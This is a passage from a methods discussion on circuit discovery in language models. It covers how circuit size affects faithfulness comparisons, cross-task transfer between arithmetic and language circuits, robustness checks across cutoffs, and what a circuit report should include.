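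Comparing faithfulness at equal size leads to the same conclusion. The standard model scores higher from 64 to 512 edges, and the robust model scores higher at every tested size from 1,000 to 16,000. Doubling a budget of 512 edges would therefore reverse the comparison. Reporting faithfulness at both budgets would show this reversal, but the area under the curve or a single threshold does not.

Matching the models' ability on the task matters as much as comparing them over a range of sizes. Faithfulness compares each circuit with its own model, so a circuit could look small and faithful because its model had partly lost the behaviour. On Greater-Than, the robust model scored 0.442 and the standard model 0.671, and Elimadi does not use that task to test the main claim.

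### Separate circuits for language and arithmetic

In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) checked a different kind of finding at three circuit sizes. They used EAP-IG to find circuits for ten tasks in five language models, with 500 prompt pairs per task. Some tasks required arithmetic, such as working out 2 * 1 + 3 in digits or in words. Others required only language, such as choosing the right verb form. A third kind used arithmetic expressions but required no calculation, such as spelling one out.

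They then ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. The table shows part of the results for Qwen3-8B, where each circuit has 2.5% of the edges.

| Circuit for | Faithfulness on arithmetic | On spelling out | On verb agreement | On pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Spelling out expressions | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.48 |
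| Pronouns | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.01 |

The arithmetic circuit recovers essentially nothing on the two language tasks, but the language circuits recover 0.23 and 0.24 on arithmetic, about 40% of what the arithmetic circuit recovers on that task.

The fixed budget may contribute to this, because 2.5% of the edges gives a faithfulness of only 0.60 on arithmetic but 0.98 or more on the other three tasks. The heatmaps divide each result by the faithfulness of the target task's own circuit, which puts the tasks on a common scale but hides how incomplete the arithmetic circuit is. Kisako and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with 5% of the edges, and again with each task's smallest circuit with faithfulness above 85%.

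The broad separation between arithmetic and language remained in both cases, but a narrower finding held up less well. At 2.5%, the circuit for spelling out expressions recovered 0.48 on arithmetic, or 80% of what the arithmetic circuit did, which suggests that the two tasks share much of their mechanism. This transfer weakened when each task's circuit had to exceed 85% faithfulness. Kisako and colleagues think the 2.5% budget had given the spelling circuit edges that spelling does not need. This is plausible because the circuit had a faithfulness of 0.98 at that size, so it could lose edges and still meet the threshold.

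It helps to ask whether changing the circuit size would strengthen or weaken the finding. Every circuit works on every task once it includes the whole model, so circuits that look separate at 2.5% must stop looking separate by 100%. A claim of separation is therefore more convincing if it holds for larger circuits, and checking at 5% was a step in the right direction. But 5% is only double the original size, and Kisako and colleagues show the results for only one of their five models. A curve of cross-task faithfulness against size would show where the separation ends.

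Overlap between circuits needs a similar correction, because larger circuits share more edges by chance. If two circuits each contain a random share *p* of the edges, the expected number of shared edges divided by the number in either circuit is about

$$\frac{p^2}{2p-p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

Two random circuits of the same size have an expected overlap, measured as intersection over union, of about 1.3% when each contains 2.5% of the edges, 2.6% at 5% and 33% at 50%. A rise in overlap from one circuit size to the next is evidence of a shared mechanism only if it exceeds the rise expected by chance.

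### Moving the cutoff one step

By contrast, Bayat Makou and colleagues argued that circuits which look different perform the same computation. To check whether this depended on their ACDC cutoff, they re-extracted the control-condition circuit in each Pythia model using the next lower and next higher cutoffs on their grid. They then divided each circuit's average accuracy in the four token-frequency conditions by its accuracy in the control condition. A ratio near 1 means the circuit works about as well on rare or common tokens as on the mixture it was extracted from.

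| Model | Edges at lower, chosen and higher cutoff | Transfer ratio at each |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 590, 436, 295 | 0.770, 0.755, 0.731 |
| Pythia-160m | 2,138, 1,396, 904 | 0.996, 0.993, 0.965 |
| Pythia-410m | 5,949, 3,444, 2,073 | 0.993, 0.984, 0.968 |
| Pythia-1b | 1,425, 939, 551 | 0.967, 0.954, 0.919 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 3,770, 2,097, 1,197 | 0.913, 0.935, 0.880 |

The largest circuit in each row has two to three times as many edges as the smallest, but the ratio stays within 5.5 percentage points of its value at the chosen cutoff. The ratios for Pythia-70m are low mostly because the full model itself does much worse on rare tokens. Dividing the full model's accuracies in the same way gives 0.79.

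Smaller circuits are the harder test here, because larger circuits should transfer better whatever the mechanism. In all five models, the ratio fell when the higher cutoff removed more edges. The drops are small enough that the conclusion still holds at these sizes, but a much smaller circuit might transfer noticeably worse.

In a second check over a wider range, Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked edges with EAP-IG and built circuits at ten sizes, from a tenth to five times the ACDC circuit's edge count. They compared each circuit's accuracy in the condition it came from with its accuracy in the others. The advantage in the original condition was at most 4.6 points across all models and sizes.

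Some of the ten sizes are stronger evidence than others, because a circuit that barely works cannot show much of an advantage anywhere. At the same size as the ACDC circuits, the EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy in the four larger models. At the smallest size where they recovered at least half, the advantage was between 0.8 and 4.6 points across all five models. A large specialisation for token frequency is therefore unlikely, but a small one remains possible. A report should show faithfulness alongside the finding at each size, so that readers can see where the circuits work reasonably well.

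### What a report should include

A report on a circuit should include these six items:

- The faithfulness curve, as a table of values as well as a plot. Readers can then apply their own threshold or recalculate an area, as the example above does with Elimadi's figures. The table is only interpretable if the report also describes the graph, the ablation, the task score and the method of ranking and selecting edges.
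- The rule that selected the circuit, its setting, and whether the researchers fixed it before seeing the results. "The first of 16 tested sizes with a faithfulness of at least 85%" is specific enough for someone else to repeat. "A faithful circuit" is not.
- The main finding at neighbouring sizes, such as half and twice the chosen number of edges. Researchers should fix these sizes in advance too, so that they cannot choose the neighbours that agree with them.
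- The faithfulness of random circuits with the same number of edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges, and every circuit beat all 100. This is a minimum requirement, since random circuits usually recover almost nothing until they are very large, and passing it says little about whether the size is right.
- Results from repeated extractions with different samples of prompts. The report should give both the overlap between the circuits and their faithfulness at each size.
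- Results on held-out prompts, which the researchers used neither to rank edges nor to choose the size.

Repeated extractions should be compared on both measures because either can mislead on its own. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a method would achieve perfect overlap if it returned the same circuit for every task. Its own method, CEAP, generally produced more consistent circuits than EAP-IG but was not consistently more faithful. By contrast, in Bayat Makou and colleagues' largest model, repeated runs shared only about a quarter of their edges, but the circuits worked equally well on one another's prompts.

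Geng and colleagues show how to hold circuit size constant across repeated runs. In each run, they gave all four discovery methods the same 100 prompts and used separate prompts for evaluation. ACDC has no setting for the number of edges, so they recorded the order in which it removed edges and stopped at the size they wanted. The same record could provide a whole curve from one run, although the circuits along it may differ from those ACDC would find with a different cutoff.

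A researcher who uses data to choose the circuit size needs to split the prompts three ways, so that the final results come from prompts that were not used to find the circuit or choose its size. For the copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues generated 1,500 sequences per condition for each repetition. They used 1,050 to find circuits, 225 to choose the cutoff and 225 for the final results.

The extra compute depends on the method. With a fixed ranking, each additional point on the curve takes one more circuit evaluation. Kisako and colleagues needed about five GPU-hours to rank the edges for one model and task, and about 20 to run all ten circuits on all ten tasks at one size. Repeating the full comparison at two more sizes would therefore add about 40 GPU-hours per model. ACDC needs a new run for each cutoff, and Bayat Makou and colleagues used about 289 GPU-hours on threshold sweeps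 alone.

For Elimadi's standard model on IOI, the circuit chosen under an 85% threshold has 1,000 edges (3.1% of the graph) and a faithfulness of 0.87. Faithfulness is 0.73 at the next smaller size, 512 edges, and 0.89 at the next larger, 2,000 edges. For the robust model, it is 0.61 at 512 edges, 0.91 at 1,000 and 0.97 at 2,000. Doubling the standard model's circuit therefore gains little faithfulness, while halving it loses a lot. The standard model's circuit is more faithful than the robust model's at 512 edges, but less faithful at 1,000 and 2,000.
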